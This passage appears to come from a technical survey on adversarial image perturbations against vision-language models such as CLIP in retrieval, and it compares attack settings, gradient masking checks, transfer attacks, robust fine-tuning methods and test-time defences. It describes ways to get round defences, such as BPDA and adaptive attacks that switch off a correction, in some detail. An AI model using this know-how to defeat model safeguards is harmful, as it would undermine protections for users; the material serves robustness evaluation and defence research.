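| 16/255 | 5/255 | 4.6/255 | 29% |

From 8/255 to 16/255 the budget doubles, but the useful change grows by less than a tenth.

Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the budget and shrinks in proportion to the step size. With a fixed step size, an attack that uses ten steps at a budget of 2/255 should therefore use 80 at 16/255. Setting the step size to a tenth of the budget and keeping ten steps takes less compute, but a pixel value then reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. If one step moves it back, it ends at 80% of the budget.

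An attack can have enough steps to reach the perturbation limit and still be weak. In the test by Luo and colleagues, eight steps of 1/255 from the clean image could bring every pixel value to the limit of 8/255, but the recall of fine-tuned CLIP did not level off until about 50 steps per stage. The gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack probably needs the extra steps to correct its early choices.

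More steps can also make an attack worse, as in the classifier test where the success of iterative FGSM peaked after two iterations. Tao and colleagues explain this by rewriting the signed step for pixel value $i$ with slope $g_i$:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)=\frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i$$

The attack in effect multiplies the slope by $\alpha/|g_i|$, a factor that grows as the slope flattens near the best position. For example, if a pixel value would do the most damage at 3 levels above the original and each step is 2 levels long, the value jumps back and forth between 2 and 4 levels above the original. The proposed remedy prevents this factor from growing. With ten iterations at 8/255, it raised SGA's image-to-text attack success rate on Flickr30k from 21.58% to 29.30% for attacks transferred from CLIP ViT to ALBEF.

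An attack may use its whole budget and still optimise the wrong objective. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image classification at 8/255. One attacked image lowered the probability of the right class to 30%, but the attack failed because the most likely wrong class had only 20%. Another left the right class at 35% but succeeded because it raised a wrong class to 57%. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the right class, so it was higher for the failed image (1.196 against 1.057), and an attack that maximises this loss would select that image. In the dog example, the single step away from caption A failed for the same reason.

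Attacking with the wrong objective may also explain part of a plateau that Mei and colleagues found in captioning and question answering, where budgets beyond 8/255 added little. They suspect that damage to the vision encoder's output doesn't fully carry over to the features that the language model receives. For captioning, a simpler explanation is that the score could barely fall further, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score had already dropped from 115.5 to 7.1 at 4/255. Their hypothesis is more plausible for questions about text in images. Accuracy on these questions fell from 37.1% to 10.1% at 4/255 and only to 9.4% at 8/255, even though an attack with access to the whole model reduced it to zero.

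Software can also cause a plateau. Cinà and colleagues note that many libraries return the image from the last iteration, whereas their benchmark keeps the best one found. If a library returns the last image, an attack that oscillates can find a successful image but return one that fails.

A tester can check whether an attack's steps are too short or too few by measuring the share of pixel values that end at the edge of the budget. A low share at large budgets suggests that they are, and the tester should then lengthen the steps and keep doubling their number until recall stops falling. The largest change to any single pixel value is less informative, because a random start can bring a few values close to the limit before the attack begins.

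### Gradients that give no useful direction

In gradient masking, a model's gradients don't lead an attack to the perturbations that would fool the model, even though they exist. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters CLIP. Tiny changes almost never alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its random starting point, and recall stays high at budgets where undefended CLIP's recall falls to zero.

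Rounding pixel values to multiples of 16 protects the model much less than it appears to. An attacker can compute a perturbation of 8/255 on CLIP without the rounding. When the defense then rounds the perturbed image, about half of the changed values move to the next multiple, 16 levels away, so much of the attack survives. The attacker can also use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient.

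Carlini and colleagues list checks that expose this problem in classifiers. They carry over to retrieval with few changes:

| Check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the budget | Every query fails |
| Raise the budget | Attack success doesn't fall |
| Replace a single step with many | Attack success doesn't fall |
| Double the number of iterations | Attack success stays the same, or the attack needed more |
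| Use a gradient-free attack | It succeeds less often than the white-box attack |
| Transfer an attack from a similar, undefended model | It succeeds less often than the white-box attack |
| Try random noise of the same size | It succeeds less often than the white-box attack |

With no limit on the budget, the attacker can simply swap the photo for another one, so an attack that still fails is broken.

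A gradient-free attack estimates the slopes from the model's scores or, in the strictest version, uses only its final answers, which in retrieval would be the ranked list. It may need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a tester would normally run it on a small sample. The results should be compared with those of a white-box attack image by image, because the white-box attack can do better on average and still fail on images where the gradient-free attack succeeds. Those failures show where the gradients are failing. Models that add random noise can also defeat gradient-free attacks, so Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the randomness first to confirm that the attack works at all.

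A failed check doesn't identify the cause. At 8/255, the transfer attack by Li and colleagues defeats about 98% of the image queries that CLIP ResNet normally gets right, while white-box PGD defeats about 90%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the transfer attack also changes a word. But CLIP ResNet has no defence that would hide its gradients, and white-box SGA defeats every query, so ten-step PGD itself is probably the cause. Passing every check doesn't prove robustness either, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as sufficient.

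Recent tests of defended CLIP models, mostly in classification, follow this advice unevenly. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses 100-step PGD and two versions of APGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. It calls the APGD pair AutoAttack, but the full AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free attack. Because all the attacks it uses follow gradients, they could all fail together on a model with masked gradients. A budget of 4/255 is also too small to show whether success eventually reaches 100%. The PGD attack does work on undefended CLIP, reducing its accuracy to 0.0% on all eight datasets.

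Defences that act only when an image arrives need especially careful testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. One such defence is the test-time counterattack, which adds a second perturbation to undo the attacker's. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that this counterattack gave only limited robustness against 100-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image embedding, reports tests against adaptive attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests several kinds of attack over a range of budgets, and criticises earlier defences for fixing the strength of their correction to suit a narrow range. The performance of such a defence could stay flat within that range and drop steeply just beyond it.

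Thorough tests are rare partly because they take a lot of computing time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, needed 5.4 hours on an H100 GPU to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images against one large classifier. They use AutoAttack and 50-step PGD as references for ranking models but treat neither as ground truth. Their own score needs one gradient per image and ranks about 84% of model pairs in the same order as the references. It also relies on gradients, so it can't replace a gradient-free check.

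Diagnosing failed attacks automatically takes less work. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) defines six indicators that detect when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong and matches them with fixes, tested on more than 15 models in three fields.

Retrieval studies mostly attack undefended models, so when an attack stops gaining, too few steps are a more likely cause than masked gradients. Practice is improving. For example, Li and colleagues reran older attacks with 50 steps to match their own.

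### Transfer attacks fit their source model

A transferred perturbation can use its whole budget, defeat its source model completely and still do little to the target. To see why, let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source's and the target's margins. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ that follows the signs of $g_s$ lowers the target's margin by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})=\epsilon\,(2p-1)\,\|g_t\|_1$$

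where the right side assumes that the target's slopes are all the same size and $p$ is the share of pixel values on which the two models' signs agree. If the signs agree on 55% of the values, $2p-1$ is 0.1, and the transferred attack needs ten times the budget of a white-box attack. A query that fails at 1/255 in a white-box test would hold until 10/255.

In this calculation, the curve stretches along the budget axis but doesn't level off. A stretched curve can look flat over a short range of budgets, but a lasting plateau also requires the agreement between the models to shrink as the attack goes on. This happens if the later steps exploit details that only the source model has, which is how the MAA paper explains the small gains of ordinary attacks at larger budgets.

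At a fixed budget, success on the target model depends heavily on the attack method. Tao and colleagues attacked the classifier ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on another classifier, Inception-v3. They used AutoAttack and OPS, an attack that picks random transformations of the image at each iteration. Both succeeded on 99.5% of images against ResNet-50, but against Inception-v3 AutoAttack succeeded on only 13.9% and OPS on 98.2%. A curve drawn with AutoAttack would have made Inception-v3 look highly robust at a budget where OPS almost always succeeded.

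The choice of source matters in retrieval as well. Mei and colleagues used FARE, a version of CLIP further trained on attacked images, instead of ordinary CLIP as the source. The image-to-text ASR of VEAttack rose from 16.58% to 35.35% against ALBEF and from 44.06% to 55.17% against the convolutional version of CLIP. They suggest that fooling FARE takes larger changes to the features that carry meaning, and that other models share more of those features.

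To find out why a transfer attack has plateaued, a tester can keep the budget fixed and change the source model, combine several source models, or add random image transformations. If the attack then succeeds more often on the target, the plateau came from the old perturbations. A white-box attack on the target shows how far an attacker with full access could reduce recall.

### How to diagnose a plateau

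The checks below go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Count the queries that still succeed. If only a handful are left, score the same images at R@10 or by average rank, and repeat the comparison at smaller budgets. If part of the query stays clean, measure recall with a grey picture too.
2. For a transfer curve, run a white-box attack on the target at one budget in the flat range. If recall collapses, try other source models and image transformations before drawing any conclusion about transfer.
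3. For a white-box curve, measure the share of pixel values at the edge of the budget. Scale the step size with the budget, double the number of iterations until recall settles, and keep the best image from each run.
4. Plot the lead of the best correct caption over the K-th best wrong one. If the attack's objective improves while this lead stays the same, attack the lead directly. If neither moves, check whether the gradient is zero or changes at random.
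5. Run the attack at 128/255. An R@1 above 0.1% for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30k means that the attack is failing.
6. Attack a sample of the surviving queries with random noise, a gradient-free method and perturbations from a similar model without the defence. Add every success to the curve, and use the queries that only these attacks defeat to repair the white-box attack.

If the curve is still flat after all this, the plateau may be real. Some queries could have small critical budgets and the rest much larger ones, with few in between. Even then, a better attack could lower the curve.

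## How much recall does robust training preserve as the budget grows?

Undefended CLIP has almost no recall at a budget of 2/255. Versions trained to resist attacks do much better, and the best keep between 60% and 78% of their clean R@1 at that budget. However, the protection falls quickly once the budget exceeds the one used in training, and the training usually lowers recall on unattacked images. The main retrieval tests of these models cover only one or two budgets, so the evidence about larger budgets comes largely from classification.

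### Training against an attacker

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on attacked images. With $\theta$ for the weights of the image encoder, $v$ for an image and $t$ for its text, it solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(v,t)}\Big[\max_{\|v'-v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;v',t)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the permitted image with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on that image. In practice, a few steps of PGD produce attacked images for each batch using the current weights, and one training step then updates the weights. The next batch needs a new attack because old perturbations may no longer work on the changed model. An attack step takes about as much compute as a training step, so training with a five-step attack takes roughly six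 times as much compute as ordinary training.

The $\epsilon$ in this formula is the training budget. A tester can attack the finished model at any other budget.

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the method that most later ones build on, in 2022. Its loss is low when the attacked image matches its correct text better than the other candidate texts $t_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(v',t)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s(v',t_j)/\tau)}$$

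The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. TeCoA normally trains on ImageNet, where the texts are class names. This suits retrieval poorly, because images of a dog on a beach and a dog in the snow both have to match "a photo of a dog", and the loss doesn't reward the model for telling them apart.

FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no text at all. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder $e_0$ and pulls the embedding of the attacked image toward the one that the original model gives the clean image. For embeddings of length 1, the loss is

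$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\|e_\theta(v')-e_0(v)\|_2^2$$

If this distance were zero, the model would rank captions for the attacked image exactly as the original CLIP ranks them for the clean one. Otherwise, the drift $\Delta = e_\theta(v')-e_0(v)$ changes the lead of a correct caption $t$ over a wrong caption $u$ by $\Delta\cdot(e(t)-e(u))$, which is at most the length of the drift times the distance between the two caption embeddings.

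*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that FARE's average squared drift under attack was 0.194 on classification images, a distance of about 0.44. Two captions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, so a drift of 0.44 could change one caption's lead over the other by up to 0.28, seven times a margin of 0.04. FARE therefore gives no guarantee for a typical query. It works as well as it does because much of the drift is in directions that hardly affect the ranking.

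### Which drift matters?

Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, starts from this observation. FARE's loss penalises drift equally in every direction. Other methods keep the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. This penalises drift along the differences between the candidate texts, but not in directions that no pair of those texts covers.

Cui and colleagues look for a wider set of relevant directions in the text encoder. They take 1,000 ImageNet class names as anchors and calculate how the embedding of each anchor moves when its word vectors change slightly. Directions in which the text embedding moves a lot probably carry meaning, so drift along them gets a larger penalty. The penalties for one image combine those of all the anchors, weighted by how well each anchor matches the clean image. With $M_v$ for the resulting matrix, training minimises

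$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta^\top M_v\,\Delta$$

where the first term matches attacked images to texts and $\lambda$ is 15. A larger $\lambda$ raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack.

In classification at 2/255, TRAG drifted further than FARE, with a squared distance of 0.271, but preserved 46.3% of the original model's correct predictions under attack, against FARE's 39.7%. Most of the improvement under attack comes from combining a text-matching loss with an equal penalty on all directions, rather than from the text encoder's directions. Averaged over 16 datasets, FARE's accuracy was 57.09% clean and 29.34% under attack. TRAG's training procedure with the equal penalty reached 58.69% and 34.44%, and TRAG's matrix raised these to 59.60% and 35.09%.

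AdvFLYP changes the training data instead. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that ImageNet labels are too far from what CLIP originally learned. They train on a million image-text pairs from the web with CLIP's own contrastive loss. They compute the perturbations for a whole batch together because each image's loss depends on the others. A fuller version adds penalties for drifting embeddings and for changed predictions. In classification, the first penalty mainly preserved clean accuracy and the second mainly improved accuracy under attack.

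### Recall at 2/255

Cui and colleagues compared these methods on retrieval after fine-tuning each model on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They attacked only the pixels, using PGD at 2/255, also the paper's default training budget. The table gives R@1 for CLIP ViT-B/16 in percent, before and after the attack.

| Training | Flickr30k, image-to-text | Flickr30k, text-to-image | COCO, image-to-text | COCO, text-to-image |
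|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.60 → 0.30 | 62.08 → 0.16 | 53.18 → 0.10 | 33.32 → 0.04 |
| TeCoA | 69.20 → 45.00 | 55.96 → 34.44 | 41.32 → 21.90 | 28.02 → 15.09 |
| FARE | 78.70 → 52.50 | 61.62 → 39.34 | 45.04 → 25.66 | 31.28 → 17.41 |
| AdvFLYP | 75.90 → 54.00 | 60.38 → 42.90 | 44.64 → 27.38 | 31.52 → 19.22 |
| TRAG | 81.10 → 58.70 | 65.78 → 46.72 | 49.20 → 30.96 | 35.77 → 21.63 |

Even TeCoA preserves far more recall under attack than no robust training. The differences between the newer methods are smaller and partly reflect differences in clean recall. On Flickr30k image queries, AdvFLYP keeps 71% of its clean recall under attack and TRAG keeps 72%, so TRAG's 4.7-point lead comes almost entirely from its higher clean recall. FARE keeps 67%, and most of TRAG's lead over it comes from losing a smaller share of recall under attack.

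The loss is much smaller at R@10, where TRAG's image-to-text recall on Flickr30k falls from 97.20% to 88.70%. Many of the queries that fail at R@1 therefore still have a correct caption in the top ten.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP and with CoCa, a model that combines the two encoders of CLIP with a caption generator. These are the R@1 results on COCO, again at 2/255:

| Training | SigLIP, image-to-text | SigLIP, text-to-image | CoCa, image-to-text | CoCa, text-to-image |
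|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.90 → 0.48 | 46.26 → 0.24 | 62.88 → 3.34 | 45.60 → 1.86 |
| TeCoA | 47.78 → 22.60 | 33.29 → 15.69 | 50.10 → 23.44 | 37.62 → 17.92 |
| FARE | 53.10 → 28.00 | 39.64 → 22.55 | 54.12 → 34.52 | 40.93 → 25.78 |
| AdvFLYP | 52.02 → 32.10 | 38.29 → 22.52 | 52.32 → 33.50 | 38.08 → 24.16 |
| TRAG | 59.66 → 37.94 | 43.38 → 26.90 | 59.96 → 42.20 | 42.98 → 29.26 |

On SigLIP, TRAG's strongest competitors were two methods not in the table. AGFT, which trains the model to reproduce the original CLIP's graded predictions, reached 34.96% for image-to-text retrieval. QT-AFT, which adds detailed captions to a FARE-like loss, reached 24.34% for text-to-image. TRAG's three-point lead over AGFT is probably real, since the test used 5,000 image queries. Its 1.9-point lead over AGFT on CLIP and Flickr30k is less certain, since it amounts to 19 queries.

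All of these recall figures are upper bounds, and they can be far too high when PGD is the only attack used. In classification at 1/255, Xing and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR, a fine-tuning method that constrains the model's attention, kept 37.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would produce such a gap. Cui and colleagues' copy of the same method still had 29.32% accuracy at 2/255 against two versions of APGD, so the collapse may be specific to one implementation. Either way, the retrieval models should be tested with other attacks in addition to PGD.

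Training the image encoder also leaves the text encoder unchanged. Cui and colleagues report that the average of R@1 and R@10 for TRAG's image queries on Flickr30k is 73.70% under the pixel attack. An attack that changes only words lowers this average to 54.20%, and one that changes words and pixels separately lowers it to 35.40%. Oddly, the average is higher under Co-Attack (61.80%) than under the words-only attack, although Co-Attack can also change pixels.

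### The cost in clean recall

On Flickr30k image queries, fine-tuning lowers CLIP's clean R@1 by 13.4 points with TeCoA, 6.7 with AdvFLYP, 3.9 with FARE and 1.5 with TRAG. On COCO, the four methods rank in almost the same order, but even TRAG lowers clean R@1 by 4 points.

In text-to-image retrieval, TRAG's clean recall is higher than the original CLIP's on both datasets. Robustness didn't cause this gain, because the training data, CC3M, consists of captioned images, and more training on captions tends to improve retrieval with or without attacks. Comparing TRAG with the original CLIP therefore understates how much clean recall is lost to robust training, and CLIP fine-tuned on the same captions without attacks would be a better baseline. SigLIP and CoCa, which start with better recall, lose clean recall in both retrieval directions with every method in the two tables.

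Robust training reduces performance more as the training budget grows. In classification, Cui and colleagues trained a separate ViT-B/32 model for each budget and attacked it at the same budget. The original model's clean accuracy over the 16 datasets is 65.60%.

| Training and test budget | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.31 → 38.43 | 61.90 → 38.66 | 63.66 → 44.39 |
| 2/255 | 49.20 → 26.33 | 57.09 → 29.34 | 59.60 → 35.09 |
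| 3/255 | 42.87 → 18.87 | 52.46 → 22.80 | 56.35 → 28.12 |
| 4/255 | 37.45 → 13.95 | 47.74 → 17.88 | 54.55 → 22.18 |

When the training budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255, TeCoA loses 19 points of clean accuracy and TRAG loses 9. Each row is a different model, so the columns are not robustness curves for a single model, and a user has to pick one row.

### Beyond the training budget

Showing how robustness changes with the budget requires testing the same model at several budgets. Xing and colleagues do this for classification, using AutoAttack on models trained at a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, in percent.

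| Training at 1/255 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 16.57 | 2.49 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 34.94 | 19.01 | 4.15 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 | 20.35 | 3.98 |

Accuracy roughly halves between 1/255 and 2/255, and hardly any is left at 4/255. Robust training slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. Cui and colleagues' TeCoA model trained at 4/255 still had 13.95% accuracy at that budget, though its clean accuracy was only 37.45%. The two papers use different datasets and attacks, so the exact gap between their results means little, but it is fairly clear that a larger training budget raises accuracy under large perturbations and lowers it when perturbations are small or absent.

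For retrieval, the closest equivalent is *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, which fine-tuned ALBEF and BLIP with TeCoA and FARE. It used a training budget of 1/255 in its main comparison and probably also for the results in the next table. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD at R@1 on Flickr30k, averaged over the two retrieval directions.

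| Model | Training | Clean R@1, image-to-text / text-to-image | ASR, 2/255 | ASR, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | None | 95.9 / 85.6 | 81.7 | 96.6 |
| ALBEF | TeCoA | 92.3 / 81.4 | 84.5 | 99.1 |
| ALBEF | FARE | 91.2 / 80.8 | 79.2 | 98.2 |
| BLIP | None | 97.2 / 87.3 | 86.1 | 99.9 |
| BLIP | TeCoA | 81.5 / 68.0 | 59.0 | 97.2 |
| BLIP | FARE | 79.4 / 65.6 | 58.8 | 94.2 |

The table reverses the paper's labels for the clean columns because the larger numbers come in steps of 0.1 points, which fits 1,000 image queries, and the smaller ones in steps of 0.02, which fits 5,000 captions. The table uses the appendix's figures for BLIP with FARE, but the main text gives higher clean recall (89.7% and 77.7%).

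Robust training lowers ALBEF's clean recall by about four points, and PGD still succeeds about as often as before. BLIP becomes much more robust at 2/255 but loses 16 to 22 points of clean recall, and nearly all of the robustness gain disappears at 4/255. APGD is the stronger attack on BLIP with FARE at 2/255, with an average success rate of 64.7%.

These rates are hard to convert to recall because they apparently leave out some queries that failed without an attack. In one retrieval direction, undefended BLIP's rates all fit whole numbers of failures among 997 queries, while nearly all of the rates with TeCoA fit whole numbers among 924. If the omitted queries also fail under attack, R@1 at 2/255 is about 41% with TeCoA and 17.5% without it. At 4/255, it is about 3% with TeCoA and 0.1% without it.

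The study proposes function-word de-attention (FDA). Inside the multimodal encoder, FDA subtracts the attention that comes from words like "the" and "of", on the theory that attackers can easily exploit these words. Adding it to TeCoA on BLIP lowers the average success rate of PGD from 59.0% to 54.7% at 2/255, but only from 97.2% to 96.6% at 4/255.

TCL appears only in the targeted tests, which don't measure lost recall. Those tests also give little evidence that training with a small budget helps. In one direction, APGD at 4/255 succeeds in 81.1% of cases without a defence, 80.6% with TeCoA and 81.0% with FARE.

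### R-Adapt and the early layers

Retraining the whole encoder may not be necessary. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with those of a FARE model, one after another from the input onward, and attacked the resulting hybrids as classifiers at 4/255. On the object photos of Caltech256, ordinary CLIP's accuracy under attack was 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised it to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On flower photos, the deeper FARE layers lowered accuracy with and without an attack, probably because they had specialised in ImageNet.

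Nie and colleagues then examined what the two early parts do. FARE's embedding layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. Its first attention block gives nearly the same output for any picture. The average similarity between its outputs for a plain white image and for random photos was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

R-Adapt imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and replaces most of the first attention block's output with a fixed pattern, the anchor. The image still reaches the later layers through a connection that bypasses the attention. In R-Adapt+, the output is 80% anchor and 20% the usual output. Only the anchor needs training, and 2,000 images attacked at 4/255 are enough.

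The retrieval results on Flickr30k, all image-to-text, look remarkable. FARE's training budget is also 4/255.

| Attack budget | CLIP, R@1 / R@10 | FARE, R@1 / R@10 | R-Adapt+, R@1 / R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 / 99.2 | 78.3 / 97.7 | 83.6 / 99.0 |
| 2/255 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 77.8 / 97.5 | 79.7 / 98.4 |
| 4/255 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 77.3 / 97.3 | 77.5 / 97.8 |

R-Adapt+ lowers clean R@1 by 2.4 points, while FARE lowers it by 7.7. Under attack, R-Adapt+ leads FARE by 19 queries at a budget of 2/255 but by only two at 4/255, so the two methods are effectively tied at the larger budget.

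The FARE column is strange because it shows a loss of half a point at 2/255, whereas FARE lost 26 points in Cui and colleagues' test at the same budget, in the same direction and on the same dataset. The training differed, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the classification results disagree in the same way. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested FARE at 4/255, accuracy fell from 47.74% to 17.88%. Nie and colleagues did the same with APGD and report a fall from 56.2% to 52.8%.

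The most likely explanation is that the attack in Nie and colleagues' tests was poorly matched to the defended models. The best evidence is that adding only the blur to CLIP raised its accuracy on Caltech256 at 4/255 from 0% to 57.5% under AutoAttack. On an image 224 pixels wide, this blur has a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels. It erases a checkerboard of single pixels, but a smooth wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 94% of its strength. An attacker who includes the blur in the gradient would use coarser patterns, against which such a mild blur should offer little protection. APGD, normally stronger than plain PGD, was also the weaker attack on R-Adapt+ at 4/255, leaving it with 57.2% accuracy compared with 53.5% under PGD.

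All this would fit if the perturbations were made on ordinary CLIP and then transferred to the defended models. In that case, the 79.7% and 77.5% are recall under a transfer attack and can't be meaningfully compared with TRAG's 58.7%. The finding about early layers would then show which layers of the hybrids stop a perturbation made for a different model, but it would say little about which layers resist an attacker who has the hybrid's own gradients. Repeating the test with gradients taken through the blur and the anchor would settle the matter with fairly little effort.

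### Defences that act when the image arrives

Test-time defences skip training and try to repair each image or its embedding as it comes in. A defender then doesn't know the attacker's budget, and a correction strong enough for 16/255 can spoil a clean image. *ReACT-CLIP* sets the correction separately for each image:

1. Add weak noise and strong noise to the image, and measure how far each moves the embedding.
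2. Compute $r$, the relative increase in movement from weak to strong noise. It tends to be larger for more strongly attacked images.
3. Add fresh noise with a standard deviation of $0.03+0.042\,r$ to several copies of the image, and average their embeddings.
4. Move the original embedding toward this average and beyond it.
5. Apply the correction only if $r$, plus a measure of how much the predictions change when the image is slightly shifted or cropped, exceeds a threshold.

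With pixel values from 0 to 1, the added noise is about 8 of the 256 levels when $r$ is 0 and 29 levels when $r$ is 2. That much noise often destroys fine-grained perturbations.

The results are for classification. Under ten-step PGD, average accuracy over 12 datasets stays near 60% as the perturbation budget grows from 1/255 to 16/255, and the test extends to 32/255. In retrieval, the gallery's captions could replace the class names in step 5, but a correction that restores the right class might not restore the right caption among thousands of similar ones.

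The attack behind this flat curve targets only CLIP, not the defence. For each photo, it produces one image that fools the undefended model, and the test checks whether the defence can repair it. The true curve depends on every permitted image, including those that fool the model and the defence together. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for these in at least two ways. One is to average the gradient over many random draws of noise, so that the corrected embedding also ends up near a wrong text. The other is to fool CLIP while keeping the score in step 5 below the threshold, which switches the correction off. Either might fail at a given budget, but the 60% result doesn't show that it would.

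In the function-word study, FDA was much less effective against an attack informed by how it works. In targeted tests on BLIP at 2/255, FDA cut the success rate of ordinary APGD in one direction from 63.26% to 18.96%. When the attack also masked the function words that FDA works on, FDA cut the rate only from 50.19% to 40.98%.

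## How large can a perturbation be before the picture itself changes?

When an attack pushes "a dog runs on a beach" out of the top results, the model has made an error only if the picture still shows a dog on a beach. With a large enough budget, the attacker can paint over the dog, and the model is then right to rank the caption low. A recall curve therefore measures robustness only where the captions still fit. Most studies of large budgets test whether people can see the perturbation, but a caption can still fit a visibly perturbed image, just as people can easily name the subject of a grainy photo. At 2/255 and 4/255, where undefended CLIP loses nearly all its recall, the original captions almost certainly still fit. Their fit becomes doubtful at about 8/255, mostly for robustly trained models.

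### Why the l-infinity norm is a rough guide

The l-infinity norm ignores how many pixel values change and whether the changes form a pattern. Raising every value by eight levels makes a photo slightly brighter, while eight-level changes arranged in the shape of a cat might show up as a faint cat. The norm can also be large when people see almost no difference, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight shifts and rotations as examples. Moving a photo sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by all 255 levels.

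Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) observed in *VIP* that perturbations are easier to see in uniform regions of a picture than in textured ones.

A short calculation shows what large budgets permit. Suppose an attacker mixes a share $\alpha$ of another picture $u$ into the photo $v$, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

$$v'=(1-\alpha)\,v+\alpha\,u,\qquad |v'_i-v_i|=\alpha\,|u_i-v_i|\le\alpha$$

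Blending in another picture at weight $\alpha$ stays within the budget whenever $\alpha\le\epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 therefore always allows 3% of any other picture, 16/255 allows 6%, 64/255 allows 25% and 128/255 allows 50%. A second picture blended in at 25% is usually easy to see, so at 64/255 an attacker can add a new object without computing gradients.

### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

SSIM (structural similarity index measure) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between a neural network's internal activations for the two images. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

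None of the measurements in the next table comes from retrieval. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* includes two harmless edits for comparison, near-lossless JPEG compression and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing. *RAID* (2025) covers attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues hid objects from BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures.

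| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack on model confidence, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| RAID, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Attack on BLIP-2, 20/255 | 0.039 | 0.938 |
| Attack on BLIP-2, 51/255 | 0.175 | 0.804 |

Measured by average LPIPS, the confidence attack at 8/255 changes a picture about as much as the slight crop and eleven times as much as the JPEG compression. The worst single image had an LPIPS of 0.385. The study does not claim that its perturbations are invisible. Few people would notice the two pixels lost in the crop, but its SSIM score is far worse than the attack's because SSIM compares the same positions in both images and the crop moves everything slightly.

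In the RAID tests, the images get steadily worse as the budget grows. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) had already reported the same trend for transfer attacks on captioning models in *Chain of Attack*, where larger budgets barely helped the attacker. Between 8/255 and 32/255, the average score for how closely the generated captions matched the attacker's target text rose by at most 0.8 points on any of five models. The paper suggests a budget of about 8/255 as a compromise.

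A perturbation budget only sets a maximum, and the actual distortion depends on the attack. The attack on BLIP-2 distorts pictures less at 20/255 than the other two attacks do at 8/255. It stops as soon as the model no longer detects the object, so many pixel values probably never get near the limit. It also distorted pictures less with no limit (LPIPS 0.097) than with a limit of 51/255.

SSIM and LPIPS can also give inconsistent measures of how much an image has changed. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two attacks with the same budget had LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38, while SSIM was near 0.96 for both. In RAID, an LPIPS of 0.24 came with an SSIM of only 0.63.

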